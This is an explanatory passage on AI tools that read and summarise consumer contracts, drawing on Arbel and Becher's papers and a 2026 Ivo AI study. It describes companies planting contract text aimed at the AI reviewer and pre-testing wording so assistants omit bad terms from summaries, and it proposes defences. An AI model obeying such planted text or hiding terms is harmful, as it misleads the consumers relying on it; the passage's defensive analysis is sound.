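Such a tool could matter even if only some people used it. According to a summary of Arbel (2022) on Arbel's website, even an "informed minority" might push companies to compete on their contract terms, provided enough people overcome their dislike of reading contracts.

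Companies could respond to machine readers by changing the text. In *Contracts and Privacy Policies in the Age of Smart Readers*, Arbel and Becher warn that some firms can manipulate the models and that the legal system is ill-equipped to detect or deter this. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), of the contract-review company Ivo AI, found that small specialized filters did poorly at catching contract text aimed at the AI reviewer itself, while a prompted frontier model did much better.

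Companies could also offer worse terms to customers who don't use an AI reader. The informed minority would then no longer protect everyone else, because its scrutiny helps other customers only if everyone gets the same contract. The minority's influence would also weaken if its members all relied on the same model. Human readers tend to miss different things, so someone is likely to notice a bad term. If a million customers use one assistant, a company that finds a wording the assistant overlooks can hide a bad term from all of them. A company with that many customers can easily afford to test its terms on the few assistants they use.

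Arbel and Becher therefore want to keep existing consumer protections. They worry that judges and policymakers might relax them too soon, reasoning that anyone with an AI reader could have understood the contract. They also recommend ways to detect manipulation, and using laws against unfair and deceptive practices if companies discriminate between people who use AI readers and people who don't.

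Arbel and Becher's later paper, *How Smart are Smart Readers?*, supports the optimistic half of their argument. According to its abstract, models shortened consumer contracts by 66.9%, cut reading time by nearly 15 minutes and brought college-level text down to a fifth-grade level without losing much essential information. The version of the abstract on the Consumer Law & Policy Blog puts the reduction in length at 49%.

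A company could test its terms in advance to find the wording most likely to be left out of an assistant's summary. Hiding a clause this way would be harder if the assistant also showed the original text of any clause involving payment, renewal or liability, because the customer would see the clause even if the summary omitted it.
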